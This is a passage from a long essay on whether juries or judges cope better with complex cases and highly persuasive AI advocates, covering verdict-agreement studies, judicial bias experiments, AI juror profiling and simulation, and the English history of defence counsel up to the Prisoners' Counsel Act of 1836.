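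In October 2026 the government announced in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) that it was dropping the plan for shorter-sentence cases and keeping the one for fraud. The Bill passed the Commons that month. The Lords considered amendments at Report stage on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). The Bill was not yet law because it still needed a third reading in the Lords and Royal Assent.

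People defend these reforms with several arguments, each of which needs different evidence. One argument is that the reforms would reduce the backlog. Nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, where juries sit, and the Ministry of Justice's *Introduction of Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) forecast 200,000 by 2035 without decisive action. Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice, told MPs that hearing relatively low-level cases in a different kind of court would save an "enormous" amount of time, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Even if he is right, saving time is not evidence that one tribunal reaches better verdicts than another. His point also has little bearing on months-long fraud trials, which are few.

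The ministry's stated reason for judge-only fraud trials is the personal and financial burden that a months-long trial puts on jurors. This, too, is separate from whether they understand the evidence. In 2005 a fraud trial over contracts for London's Jubilee Line collapsed after 21 months. The psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock interviewed the jurors and found that they had understood the case well, though the trial's length and constant interruptions had been hard on them. One jury is weak evidence, but these were sworn jurors in the kind of case that reformers want judges to hear alone.

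TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026) records a committee debate about whether jurors can follow such cases. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, described a fraud run through a network of shell companies, with thousands of pages of bank records, encrypted messages, and expert evidence tracing money through dozens of companies in several countries. Yasmin Qureshi, a Labour MP who used to prosecute complex crime, replied that she had never seen a jury look confused or overwhelmed in her years of practice. If jurors cannot follow the evidence, Qureshi said, that is "a failure of advocacy, not a failure of the jury", and a judge would be just as confused. Another MP cited Geoffrey Rivlin, a retired judge, who thinks that a jury makes lawyers get to the point. Rivlin also thinks that the central question in a fraud trial is usually whether someone was dishonest, and that answering it takes no technical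 training.

Qureshi's experience deserves some weight, but a lawyer sees only jurors' faces. English law forbids jurors to reveal their deliberations, so a prosecutor whose jury nodded along and convicted cannot know whether they understood the accounts. Qureshi's argument and that of the American judges in the *U.S. Financial* case also both rely on the advocates to make a hard case clear. That is reassuring if the advocates are roughly equal and each can expose what the other has left out, but a superhuman advocate could make a bad case very clear.

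### Do judges and juries reach the same verdicts?

Researchers cannot usually check a verdict against the truth, so they have compared juries with judges. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had judges in 3,576 criminal trials report how they would have decided the case. The judge agreed with the jury in 78 percent of trials. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In 19 percent of trials the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and in 3 percent it convicted when the judge would have acquitted. In roughly 4,000 civil trials, judge and jury also agreed 78 percent of the time on who should win, but when they disagreed, the jury favoured plaintiffs about as often as defendants.

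Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the study with more than 300 criminal trials from four American cities and counties, and reported nearly the same rate of agreement. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod (1994) studied complexity directly in a field study of 160 trials, separating the difficulty of the law, the difficulty of the evidence, and the amount of information.

| Study | Kind of trial | Judge and jury agreed |
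|---|---|---|
| Kalven and Zeisel | Criminal | 78% |
| Kalven and Zeisel | Civil | 78% |
| Heuer and Penrod | Criminal | about 74% |
| Heuer and Penrod | Civil | about 63% |
| Eisenberg and colleagues | Criminal | about 75% |

If complexity confused jurors but not judges, the two should disagree more often in complex trials. Heuer and Penrod found no sign of this, and neither did Kalven and Zeisel when they compared trials that judges rated easy to understand with those they rated difficult. This counts against the complexity exception, but not decisively, because few of these trials were nearly as large as the Japanese electronics suit, and complexity might confuse judges and jurors in the same way.

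Agreement between judge and jury also does not show that either is right. Suppose they agree in 75 trials out of 100. If every case has a right verdict, one of them must be wrong in each of the other 25. If they share these errors equally, each is wrong in at least 12.5 trials and right in at most 87.5 percent. The statistician Bruce Spencer used similar reasoning in 2007 to estimate that juries in the data behind the later study were right in no more than 87 percent of trials. The true figure may be much lower, because the calculation does not count errors that judge and jury both made.

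A superhuman advocate might cause this kind of mistake. Suppose that it persuades both judge and jury of the wrong answer in 20 of the 100 trials, and that they decide the other 80 as before. They now agree in those 20 trials and in 60 of the others, so agreement rises from 75 to 80 percent. A court that used agreement to check on its juries would see an improvement, even though judge and jury are each right in only 70 trials instead of 87.5.

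Kalven and Zeisel's judges also rated the lawyers as evenly matched in about three-quarters of trials. The agreement figures therefore come mostly from trials between similarly skilled human lawyers, and they may not hold when an AI advocate is far better than its opponent.

### How judges go wrong

Experiments can find errors that comparisons of verdicts miss, because the experimenter knows the right answer or changes only something that should not matter. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave short written problems to 167 federal magistrate judges. In one, the judges set damages for a serious injury. Some of them first ruled on a plainly meritless motion in which an advocate claimed that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. That number was irrelevant to the damages, but the judges who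 saw the motion awarded an average of $882,000, 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average for the rest.

Another problem involved a barrel that broke loose at a warehouse and hurt someone. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90 percent chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one has a 1 percent chance. The judges had to choose a range for the probability that the workers had been careless with this barrel. Of 100,000 barrels, 100 would be carelessly secured, and 90 of these would break loose, along with 999 of the 99,900 others. The probability is therefore 90 in 1,089, or about 8 percent. Around 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range, between 0 and 25 percent, and about as many chose the range above 75 percent.

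Guthrie and colleagues concluded that the judges did better than other people typically do on problems like the barrel, but were just as easily swayed by irrelevant numbers and hindsight, and just as likely to overrate themselves. Nearly 88 percent of the judges believed that at least half of their colleagues had more decisions reversed on appeal than they did. Judges who think they are unusually hard to mislead may not seek help when they need it.

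A judge sitting alone also has to hear evidence in order to exclude it. A jury can avoid this because, as Qureshi pointed out in the clause 4 debate, the judge can send it out of the room while the lawyers argue about whether it may hear the evidence. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski reported in 2005 that judges often failed to disregard information they had ruled inadmissible, such as a confidential conversation between lawyer and client. A clever advocate could exploit this by offering evidence that is certain to be excluded.

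Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) asked 31 U.S. federal judges to decide an appeal by a general whom a war crimes tribunal had convicted of helping others to commit atrocities. The judges received the trial judgment, the statute, an earlier decision, the agreed facts and both sides' briefs. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the earlier decision supported or undermined the conviction. They also varied the defendant's character, which should have made no legal difference. He was either a remorseful Croat working for reconciliation after the war or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

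Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave nearly the same materials to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 100 times. The original long judgments did not fit into the model's memory, so it worked from summaries of them. They compared its decisions with those of the judges and of 91 students in a later experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The results were clearest when the earlier decision supported the conviction:

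| Who decided | Upheld conviction of sympathetic defendant | Upheld conviction of unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 40% | 100% |
| Students | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

The judges gave ordinary legal arguments in their written reasons and never mentioned sympathy, so a reader could not have told what had swayed the decision. The details that made the defendant sympathetic appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which advocates write in a real appeal.

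This evidence is limited. Only 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, so a few different decisions would change the percentages a great deal. Oddly, judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the earlier decision supported reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that the small sample may explain this. They add that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intentions, and that the judges were free to reject the earlier decision. The students are a poor stand-in for jurors who watch witnesses, because they had some legal training and decided the case on paper.

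The experiment does not establish that GPT-4o is the better judge either. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, an approach lawyers call formalism. The human judges behaved more as legal realists expect, letting their sense of a just result affect how they applied the law, and some people want judges to do that. A tribunal that ignores sympathy may still be open to other kinds of persuasion, which the experiment did not test.

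None of these experiments gave judges and real juries the same case with a stronger advocate on one side. They show that judges make many of the errors other people make, including some that an advocate can provoke. They do not show that judges would be as easy to mislead as jurors in a long trial, where experience might count for more. (On scientific evidence, which the complexity exception often involves, judges' own grasp of scientific method is uneven.)

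### When the advocate outclasses both

The complexity exception was designed for cases that a judge can follow and a jury can't. It would do little about an advocate who wins by persuasion, because the jurors would feel that they understood the case. The Philadelphia court's test depends on the size and difficulty of the suit, not on who is arguing it. A superhuman advocate might even make the exception harder to invoke, since a complex case that it explained well would no longer seem too complex for a jury.

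Judges do have some practical advantages. They can question the advocates, limit the length of filings, and reread the evidence. They can also take weeks or months to write a decision, by which time some of an AI advocate's effect may have faded, as it did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. How much the delay helps is uncertain, because a judge who rereads the briefs while writing will encounter the same arguments again.

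On the other hand, a judge decides alone, without fellow jurors to point out an error, and may have published hundreds of opinions that an AI advocate could study in advance. In tests by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tailoring arguments to each listener made them little more persuasive, but none of those listeners had written thousands of pages explaining what persuades them.

The due process reasoning for moving a case from a jury to a judge fails if nobody in the courtroom can check the advocate's argument. That reasoning rests on a party's right to a decision based on reasonable understanding, which a judge who cannot understand the case cannot provide either. The court could appoint a master, as *Dairy Queen* suggested for complicated accounts, but an accountant who can sort out a company's books may be unable to check an inference drawn from millions of sensor readings. An AI master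 might be able to check it, but the judge or jury would then have to trust a second system whose reasoning they could not follow.

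## Choosing the jurors

In American jury trials, lawyers can remove some prospective jurors but cannot choose their replacements. If an AI system could predict how people would vote, lawyers could use it to decide whom to remove before arguments begin.

### Questioning and striking jurors

The court summons a panel of citizens. In a stage called voir dire, the judge, the lawyers or both question them about their backgrounds and opinions. Lawyers can then object to a prospective juror in two ways. In a challenge for cause, the lawyer gives a reason to doubt the juror's impartiality, such as that the juror is the defendant's cousin, and the judge rules on it. There is no limit on the number of these challenges. In a peremptory challenge, the lawyer strikes the juror without giving a reason, but each side has only a few. In most federal felony trials the defence gets ten and the prosecution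 six, and in federal civil trials each side gets three.

Peremptory challenges let a lawyer remove a potential juror who seems biased without having to prove it, but also a fair one who is just unlikely to agree with the client. England abolished them in 1988 and Arizona in 2022, so advocates there have much less to gain from predicting how a juror will vote.

### Scientific jury selection

Lawyers used to rely on hunches and folklore to choose jurors. Social scientists offered them a more systematic method in the trial of the Harrisburg Seven, antiwar activists accused of plotting to kidnap President Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. As Cleary recounts in *Scientific Jury Selection*, the sociologist Jay Schulman and several colleagues volunteered to help the defence because they suspected that the government had chosen Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, for its conservatism. Polling suggested that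 eight in ten registered voters there held views unfavourable to the defendants.

The team surveyed more than 1,000 residents and interviewed some of them again. The results suggested that women and Democrats tended to sympathise with the defence, while religious people and college graduates did not. During jury selection the defence compared each prospective juror with this profile. The jury failed to agree on most of the charges and convicted only on a minor one, smuggling letters out of a prison.

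Nobody can say how much the method contributed, because no jury chosen in the ordinary way heard the same case. The prosecution also relied heavily on a paid informer, whom any jury might have doubted. But lawyers noticed the result, and jury consulting became an industry that mostly serves wealthy parties in civil suits.

Research suggests that jury selection has a limited effect on verdicts. Cleary cites a 1990 estimate by Solomon Fulero and Steven Penrod that it accounts for between 5 and 15 percent of the variation in verdicts. The evidence, the lawyers, the judge and the deliberations account for the rest. Age, sex, occupation and income have no consistent effect across cases, and personality is only a slightly better predictor. Attitudes relevant to the dispute predict more, though people often conceal them.

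### What a small advantage is worth

If jurors would split evenly on a case, explaining 15 percent of the variation means guessing a juror's vote correctly about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by tossing a coin. (The square root of 0.15 is about 0.39, and half of that is the improvement over the coin.) Explaining 5 percent means guessing correctly about 61 percent of the time.

Suppose in a federal felony trial, half of all potential jurors would lean towards acquittal after hearing the evidence. Twenty-eight people remain after the challenges for cause. The defence strikes ten, then the prosecution strikes six, which leaves twelve. A statistical model rates 14 of the 28 as likely to favour the defence and the other 14 as likely to favour the prosecution, and it is correct for about 69 percent of the people in each group. A side that has the model strikes people rated unfavourable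 to that side, and a side without it strikes at random.

| Who has the model | Average number of jurors leaning towards acquittal | Chance that at least seven of the twelve do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 6.0 | 39% |
| Both sides | 6.8 | 56% |
| Defence only | 7.3 | 68% |
| Prosecution only | 4.9 | 16% |

The model gains its user only about one juror, but in a case this close, one juror often decides which side starts deliberations with a majority. Kalven and Zeisel found that American juries usually reach the verdict the early majority favours. In a lopsided case the model would be almost useless, because if 95 jurors in 100 would convict, the defence could not find enough of the other five.

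The assumption that a lawyer without a model strikes jurors at random understates lawyers' skill, but perhaps only slightly. In studies that Cleary describes, trial attorneys were no better than undergraduates at selecting jurors.

### Profiling jurors with AI

Consultants already check prospective jurors' voter registration, court cases and property records, and some drive past their homes. This takes so much work that only big cases justify it. An AI system could read the public records and years of social media posts of everyone on a panel in minutes, then give each person a score.

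It is unclear how well such scores would predict verdicts, and no one appears to have published a test on real jurors. Youyou and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model using Facebook "likes" judged people's personalities more accurately than their friends did. But personality is a poor guide to verdicts, and most people have never posted their views on questions like a landlord's duty to repair a staircase.

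The closest evidence comes from a study that used questionnaires to predict verdicts. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) recruited 410 people online as mock jurors. Participants answered questions about themselves and their attitudes, read a summary of a lawsuit over a firing, and chose a side. Three professional jury consultants then used the questionnaires to predict the verdicts of 137 participants. The consultants' majority vote was right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent for a fairly simple machine-learning model. Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right about 57 percent of the time.

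The comparison favoured the model, which had been trained on the verdicts of the other 273 participants in the same case, while the consultants had only the questionnaires and the case materials. Some of the model's lead probably reflects that extra data rather than better judgment. This hardly matters to a litigant, because anyone with a modest budget can collect similar data by paying a few hundred people online to give verdicts on a case summary. In the felony example, if only the defence had a model and it was right 82 percent of the time, the defence's chance of starting with a majority would rise to about 87 percent.

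Real jurors would be harder to predict. Many courts allow only brief questioning, and people may answer less frankly in front of a judge than in an anonymous survey. Murthy and colleagues also tested just one case and left out participants who favoured neither side. Their model did exactly as well without demographic information, so knowing someone's age, race and income but not their opinions may help a profiler very little.

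### Rehearsing on simulated jurors

Lawyers preparing for an important trial often try out their arguments on a paid mock jury. A cheap substitute is to have a language model play each juror. Bloomberg Government's *How Litigators Can Use AI to Boost Preparation for Jury Trials* suggests that such tools may help lawyers find the story that works best with a particular jury. Reeves and Yeykelis, in *The Future of Litigation*, describe a test in which software assembled 10,000 juries from 100 simulated jurors. The most common outcome, which 23 percent of the juries reached, was the closest to a human mock jury's result. But Reeves and Yeykelis are promoting this kind of software, and a match in one case could easily be luck.

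More independent tests have had less favorable results. In 2025, the psychologists Schweitzer and Salerno compared commercially available AI jurors with people in two cases. According to an article by the law firm Holland & Hart, they found that the AI predictions differed widely from human decisions, from one another, and from one run to the next.

Harrington and Stillwell (2026) took the title of *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* from an AI model's answer when asked to invent a realistic juror. The model described the lead character of the sitcom *The Office*, a paper-company manager from Scranton, Pennsylvania. The main experiment used real people instead. About 1,200 Americans read about two men on trial together for robbery, one of whom had confessed to the police. Some versions of the confession named the other man, and others only hinted at him. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much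 the confession strengthened the case against him. Harrington and Stillwell then gave three AI models each participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education and asked for that person's rating.

| Predictor | Average error (points) | Average lean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the human average | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

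All three models did worse than guessing the average for every person. Demographics predict verdicts so weakly that perhaps no predictor could have beaten the average by much, but a good one would at least have matched it. The last column matters more for rehearsal, because a lawyer testing an argument mainly wants to know how people will react on average. GPT-4.1 predicted the overall average almost exactly, though errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. A prosecutor who relied on Claude would have thought the confession much weaker than people found it.

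These were models from 2025, but newer ones still disagree. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on JuryBench, a collection of 500 invented criminal cases. Simulated jurors of varied politics gave a verdict with and without an emotional statement from the defendant, and Wu scored each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crime. The statement didn't change most verdicts. When it did, the direction of the change depended on the model. On average, the statement made verdicts 0.55 points more lenient with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.59 points harsher with Qwen3. A defence lawyer using these simulations to decide whether the client should speak could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two models they used.

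Wu argues that simulated jurors resemble human ones in several ways, such as sometimes treating remorse as an admission of guilt. The only direct comparison involved 12 laypeople and 25 cases, and neither the laypeople nor the simulated jurors deliberated. After reading the statement, the laypeople became harsher by 0.29 points on average, while the models ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 harsher. The simulated jurors were also more lenient toward defendants whose backgrounds suited their own politics. Wu could not check this against the laypeople because nearly all of them were politically moderate.

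Other models have leaned towards acquittal. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* summarises a study in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher threshold than human jurors for convicting in sexual assault cases, and varied less. A defence lawyer who rehearsed on these models could become overconfident.

This could limit a superhuman advocate too. It could test thousands of versions of a closing speech on simulated jurors overnight, but the version that worked best on them might not work best on the real jury. Better data might fix that. Harrington and Stillwell retrained a small open model on their participants' answers and report much closer predictions, although they had no separate group of people to test it on. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, AI persuaders were more effective when a system trained on real listeners' reactions picked their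 replies.

### Tailoring the argument to the juror

An advocate who knows the jurors could also tailor the argument to them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that this works. In the study, 900 Americans each spent about ten minutes debating a subject online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. They rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

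When GPT-4 had information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it had no statistically reliable lead. People given the same information about their opponents did not become more persuasive.

Larger studies have found much less benefit from tailoring. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed political messages by GPT-4 to more than 8,000 people, and messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than the best untailored ones. Personal data added less than half a point in the later conversations described above. The debate study by Salvi and colleagues may have overestimated the benefit by chance, or personal details may help more in a debate than in a message. Newer models also persuade better than humans without any personal data, so tailoring is less needed to explain their advantage.

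At trial, a lawyer addresses all the jurors at once, and a remark aimed at juror 4 may annoy juror 9. Tailoring might work better if it drew on something more personal than age and education. In 2016, before a copyright trial between Oracle and Google, Judge William Alsup warned that a lawyer who learned that a juror's favourite book was *To Kill a Mockingbird* could build an argument about copyright around that novel to win the juror over. He asked both companies not to research the jurors online, and they agreed.

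### Legal limits

Without such an agreement, lawyers can generally read whatever a juror has made public online. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules shape legal ethics in most states, advised in 2014 that lawyers may do this but may not send a request to see more, because that would be contacting the juror. An AI system working for a lawyer could therefore read a juror's public posts but not send a friend request to see the private ones.

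The Constitution limits how lawyers may use the information. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. Later decisions extended the rule to defence lawyers, civil trials and strikes based on sex. If the pattern of strikes looks discriminatory, the lawyer must give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether that reason is genuine.

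A score from a model makes that decision harder. The lawyer may sincerely say that the software rated the juror poorly, without knowing that the rating depended on a postcode or a hairstyle magazine that stood in for race. Removing race from the data does not prevent this. In the study by Murthy and colleagues, the opinions that best predicted verdicts were about discrimination and fairness at work, on which people of different races often differ. Murthy and colleagues did not test whether strikes based on their model would have removed more Black jurors than white ones.

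Under ABA Formal Opinion 517 (2025), lawyers must reject advice from a consultant or an AI program if they know, or reasonably should know, that following it would be unlawful discrimination. They should also learn in general terms how the program ranks jurors. This makes it harder for them to plead ignorance of how the program works, but a general understanding may not reveal which patterns a complicated model relies on.

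### If both sides profile

If both sides profile the jury with equally good models, their advantages would roughly cancel in a civil trial where each side has three strikes. AI may make it more likely that both sides have this help. Full consulting services can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Murthy and colleagues suggest that cheap models could bring similar help to public defenders and small firms. In the felony example, however, better prediction favours the defence even when both sides have it, because the defence has more strikes.

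Profiling by both sides might also fail to cancel out because a lawyer can remove a juror but cannot put one back. AI persuaders had a somewhat larger advantage among people who knew less about the issue, so an AI advocate with a weak case in a fraud trial would want to strike the accountant on the panel. The opponent could respond only by striking someone else. If each side also removed the people most firmly set against it, the remaining twelve might be unusually easy to persuade, which would increase the advocate's effect on the verdict. No one seems to have tested this, but it suggests that courts worried about AI advocates have more reason than before to follow Arizona.

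### Profiling judges

Moving the case to a judge would not end profiling. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues (2020) trained a model on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Given only the judges' surnames, the model correctly predicted whether the court would find a violation in about 65 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of this accuracy may reflect which countries' cases each judge hears. In 2019, France made it a crime to publish analyses of how named judges decide.

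Parties usually cannot strike a judge without showing a reason such as a conflict of interest, though California lets each side reject one judge without proving bias. Plaintiffs can also often choose among several courts. Once the parties know who the judge is, they can decide what to emphasise. Federal judges seemed open to sympathy in the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated. If an advocate learned from a model that a particular judge was too, the advocate would put the defendant's remorse on the first page of the brief.

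## Deciding whether counsel may address the jury: England from the 1720s to 1836

A court that fears a persuasive advocate can forbid the advocate to address the jury. From the 1730s, English judges let defence lawyers question witnesses in felony trials, but the lawyers could not address the jury until Parliament changed the law in 1836. The debates over that change are probably the fullest record of concern within a legal system that skilled advocates would overpower juries.

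### Why accused felons had no lawyer

Felonies included murder, rape, robbery and nearly all theft. Beattie (1991) explains in *Scales of Justice* that a person accused of a felony could get a lawyer's help on points of law, but had to challenge the evidence and present a defence alone. Victims usually acted as prosecutors and could hire a lawyer, though few did. In most trials the judge was the only lawyer taking part.

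The rule did not apply to the least serious crimes or to the most serious one. People accused of misdemeanours could have a full defence by counsel, and from 1696 so could people accused of high treason. Parliament distrusted the judges in treason trials, who had openly favoured the Crown under the later Stuart kings. The exception for misdemeanours produced some odd results. Certain coining offences, for example, were misdemeanours the first time and felonies the second, so a defendant's lawyer could address the jury at the first trial but not at the second, even if the same witnesses gave the same kind of evidence.

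William Hawkins gave the best-known defence of the rule in his *Treatise of the Pleas of the Crown*. He wrote in 1721 that it "requires no manner of Skill to make a plain and Honest Defence", in a passage that *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England* (Lemmings, 2005) quotes at length. He thought an innocent person's artless words would move a jury more than the eloquence of someone speaking for another. He also thought a guilty person's voice, face and manner might reveal the truth, and that a lawyer speaking instead would hide it.

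Lawyers offered other justifications. The seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke wrote that the evidence in a felony case ought to be so clear that nobody could contradict it, which would leave a defence lawyer with nothing to do. People also said the judge was counsel for the prisoner.

Lemmings thinks that Hawkins's view made some sense in the trials Hawkins knew, though later writers have mostly ridiculed him. Many defendants had little to say because a victim had caught them in the act or a constable had found the stolen goods on them. The jurors were experienced because they heard many cases, and they asked questions. At a burglary trial in 1732, an accomplice testified that a woman's shout had driven him and the defendant from a house, and that the defendant had then gone back alone for more. A juror asked how the defendant had found the nerve. The accomplice replied that they had left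 some of the goods outside, so there was little danger.

Hawkins's argument is much weaker for an innocent defendant who is frightened or inarticulate, or who faces a witness with a well-prepared lie. Such witnesses were becoming more common in the decades around 1721.

### Why judges let defence lawyers question witnesses

At first, judges made only rare exceptions. At Edward Arnold's trial in 1724, the judge let a solicitor call and question witnesses for the defendant, because someone had sworn that Arnold was not in his right mind. The judge called this the greatest indulgence a court had ever given. About ten years later, judges began to let barristers examine and cross-examine witnesses for ordinary defendants.

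Langbein (1999), in *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century*, traces the change to two developments on the prosecution's side. First, government departments such as the Mint, and some private prosecutors, had begun to hire solicitors to investigate crimes and prepare witnesses. Second, a series of statutes from 1692 offered rewards for convictions, so thief-takers, who caught criminals for money, could profit from getting innocent people convicted. Scandals revealed that some had invented evidence and coached witnesses.

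A defendant without a lawyer was poorly placed to expose a rehearsed lie. Langbein argues that judges allowed defence counsel to offset this disadvantage. Lemmings calls this account of the judges' motives conjecture, but it fits the timing, because the change came soon after the scandals. The account also explains why judges let counsel question witnesses but not address the jury. A lawyer had to question a perjured witness to expose the lie, but did not need to make a speech.

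American courts moved earlier and went further than English courts. Larson (2023), in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America*, finds that several colonies gave accused felons the right to counsel in the early eighteenth century, including Pennsylvania from 1701.

Cross-examination alone could win a case. At a 1754 trial for stealing a few shillings from a drunken man in an alehouse, the defendant's counsel damaged the victim's evidence so badly that the judge stopped the trial after the prosecution's witnesses had testified.

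### How William Garrow got round the ban

A good barrister could put much of a closing speech into his questions to witnesses. William Garrow, who had practised public speaking in London's debating clubs, was the best known for this. Beattie finds him in at least 1,000 reported cases at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1783 and 1793. He appeared for the defence in about three-quarters of them.

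In a trial in 1785 Garrow asked a thief-taker how long he had been in that business. "Longer than you have been a Counsellor", the man answered. Garrow said he knew that, because "during the eight years I attended as a student, I remember you". The jury learned from this exchange, without a speech from Garrow, that the witness made a living from catching people.

In 1790 Garrow defended William Hayward, a coachman on trial for stealing a harness from a former employer. His questions suggested that Hayward had taken the harness as a customary perk in place of unpaid wages, and that the employer was mean and vindictive. Garrow then announced that he would call no witnesses and advised Hayward to say nothing. The judge told the jury to acquit.

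Lawyers could also make legal arguments to the judge while the jury listened. When a defence barrister did this in 1784, Garrow, who was prosecuting, asked to reply because "all arguments of this sort are addressed to the Jury". The ban on speeches therefore limited advocacy much less than it seemed to, at least for defendants who could afford someone like Garrow.

Hayward's silence would have troubled Hawkins, who wanted juries to watch the accused answer the charge. Langbein's *The Historical Origins of the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination at Common Law* credits defence counsel with establishing the right to stay silent. By the 1820s, according to Lemmings, jurors were interested spectators who no longer took an active part in the questioning. Lawyers tested evidence better than most defendants could, but jurors lost some of their own means of testing it.

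### The arguments over speeches

Reformers repeatedly brought bills to Parliament from 1821. Their opponents mainly feared that defence speeches would stir up the jury. In Hansard's *Counsel to Prisoners*, the record of a Commons debate in 1833, one MP predicted that such speeches would excite passion, disturb calm judgment and bias the result. McCannon and Porreca (2022), in *The Right to Counsel*, quote Serjeant Spankie, a senior barrister, who thought duty would give way to "the fame of eloquence and the ardour of victory". He expected prosecutors, who by custom spoke with restraint in felony trials, to follow the defence's bad example.

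Lord Lyndhurst, a former Lord Chancellor who had once opposed a similar bill, answered these fears in the Lords in June 1836. According to Hansard, he pointed out that counsel already made speeches in misdemeanour trials, some of which were more bitterly fought than felony trials. He had heard very animated speeches in those trials while the jurors sat as "calm spectators". Scottish and American courts also allowed speeches for accused felons, without the predicted harm.

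This was better evidence than that of his opponents, who were guessing about a change that other courts had already made. But Lyndhurst could observe only the jurors' faces, as was true of Yasmin Qureshi with fraud juries.

Lyndhurst also doubted that passionate advocacy was the most effective kind. He thought a violent speech might put the jury off. He most feared the speech of an ingenious prosecutor who collected all the little facts of a case and arranged them to point to guilt, while expressing the hope that the prisoner could explain them. The prosecution could already make that kind of speech, and the defence could not reply to it.

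Some jurors agreed, and in 1824 a group who had served at the Old Bailey petitioned the Commons to lift the ban. According to Hansard, they complained that the prosecution's opening statement too often left a worse impression of the prisoner than the evidence alone would have. Jurors rarely say that an advocate influenced them too much, and this group asked to hear defence counsel as well, rather than to have the prosecutor silenced.

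But the reformers' fairness argument applied to fewer trials than they implied. In Beattie's sample for 1830, prosecutors had counsel in only 8 percent of roughly 2,000 felony cases at the Old Bailey, and defendants had counsel in 26 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because the published trial reports often left lawyers out. Even so, the typical trial had no prosecution speech to answer. In 1835, according to Hansard, an opponent told the Commons that the bill would more or less oblige inferior barristers to make speeches in every minor case.

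Opponents also disagreed about who would benefit. One MP expected "a trial of skill" that the prosecutor would generally win by being richer. In a July 1836 debate reported in Hansard, a peer predicted the reverse, arguing that eloquent defences would make convictions less certain and so encourage crime. Both expected verdicts to depend more on the advocate and less on the merits. Another MP had offered to solve the problem by taking counsel away from the prosecution as well.

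The reformers argued that speeches on both sides would help a jury find the truth. Stephen Lushington had told the Commons in 1824 that the aim was to make the acquittal of the innocent and the conviction of the guilty as certain as possible, not to help criminals escape. Lyndhurst granted that in nine cases out of ten the facts were so clear that a speech would make no difference. He was concerned about the tenth, such as a murder charge that rested on circumstantial evidence. Witnesses might testify from early morning until late at night, and the judge then had to sum up at once. Lyndhurst had done this himself, and said that no judge could finish such a case satisfied that he had left nothing out. A defence lawyer had the prisoner's own account to work from and could notice what the judge missed.

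In an 1834 debate reported in Hansard, an MP cited the case of Eliza Fenning, a servant condemned in 1815 for poisoning her employer's family. He called her execution a judicial murder and was certain it would never have happened if counsel could have stressed to the jury that Fenning had eaten the poison too and become very ill. The jury could have considered that fact without a lawyer, but nobody had the job of telling them why it mattered.

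Opponents also objected that if defence counsel misled the jury, the judge would have to correct the speech and might seem to take sides against the prisoner. Lyndhurst replied that jurors trusted the judge's impartiality, so a judge could mildly expose bad reasoning without entering the dispute. He also dismissed the idea that the judge was already the prisoner's counsel, since a judge never spoke privately with the prisoner and did not know the prisoner's side of the story.

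Lyndhurst could also cite a royal commission on the criminal law. The commission was mainly concerned with capital punishment, but it had taken evidence on defence counsel, and its 1836 report recommended the principle of the bill. Lyndhurst told the Lords that most of the legal profession now supported the principle too, having strongly opposed it ten or twelve years earlier.

The Prisoners' Counsel Act became law in 1836 and let accused felons make their "full Answer and Defence" through counsel. The Lords had removed a provision that would have given the accused the last word. Hansard records that William Ewart, the MP who introduced the bill, protested in the Commons that this provision had been the basis of the reform, but the Act passed without it.

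### What changed after 1836

The Act did not noticeably increase the share of Old Bailey defendants who had counsel, which Beattie put at 25.3 percent in 1840, almost the same as in 1830. Most of the growth had come earlier. Beattie's figure for 1782 was 12.8 percent, although another historian, Stephan Landsman, got 26 percent for that year by leaving out cases for which the reports gave no testimony. Most defendants could not afford a lawyer and still went without one at the end of the century.

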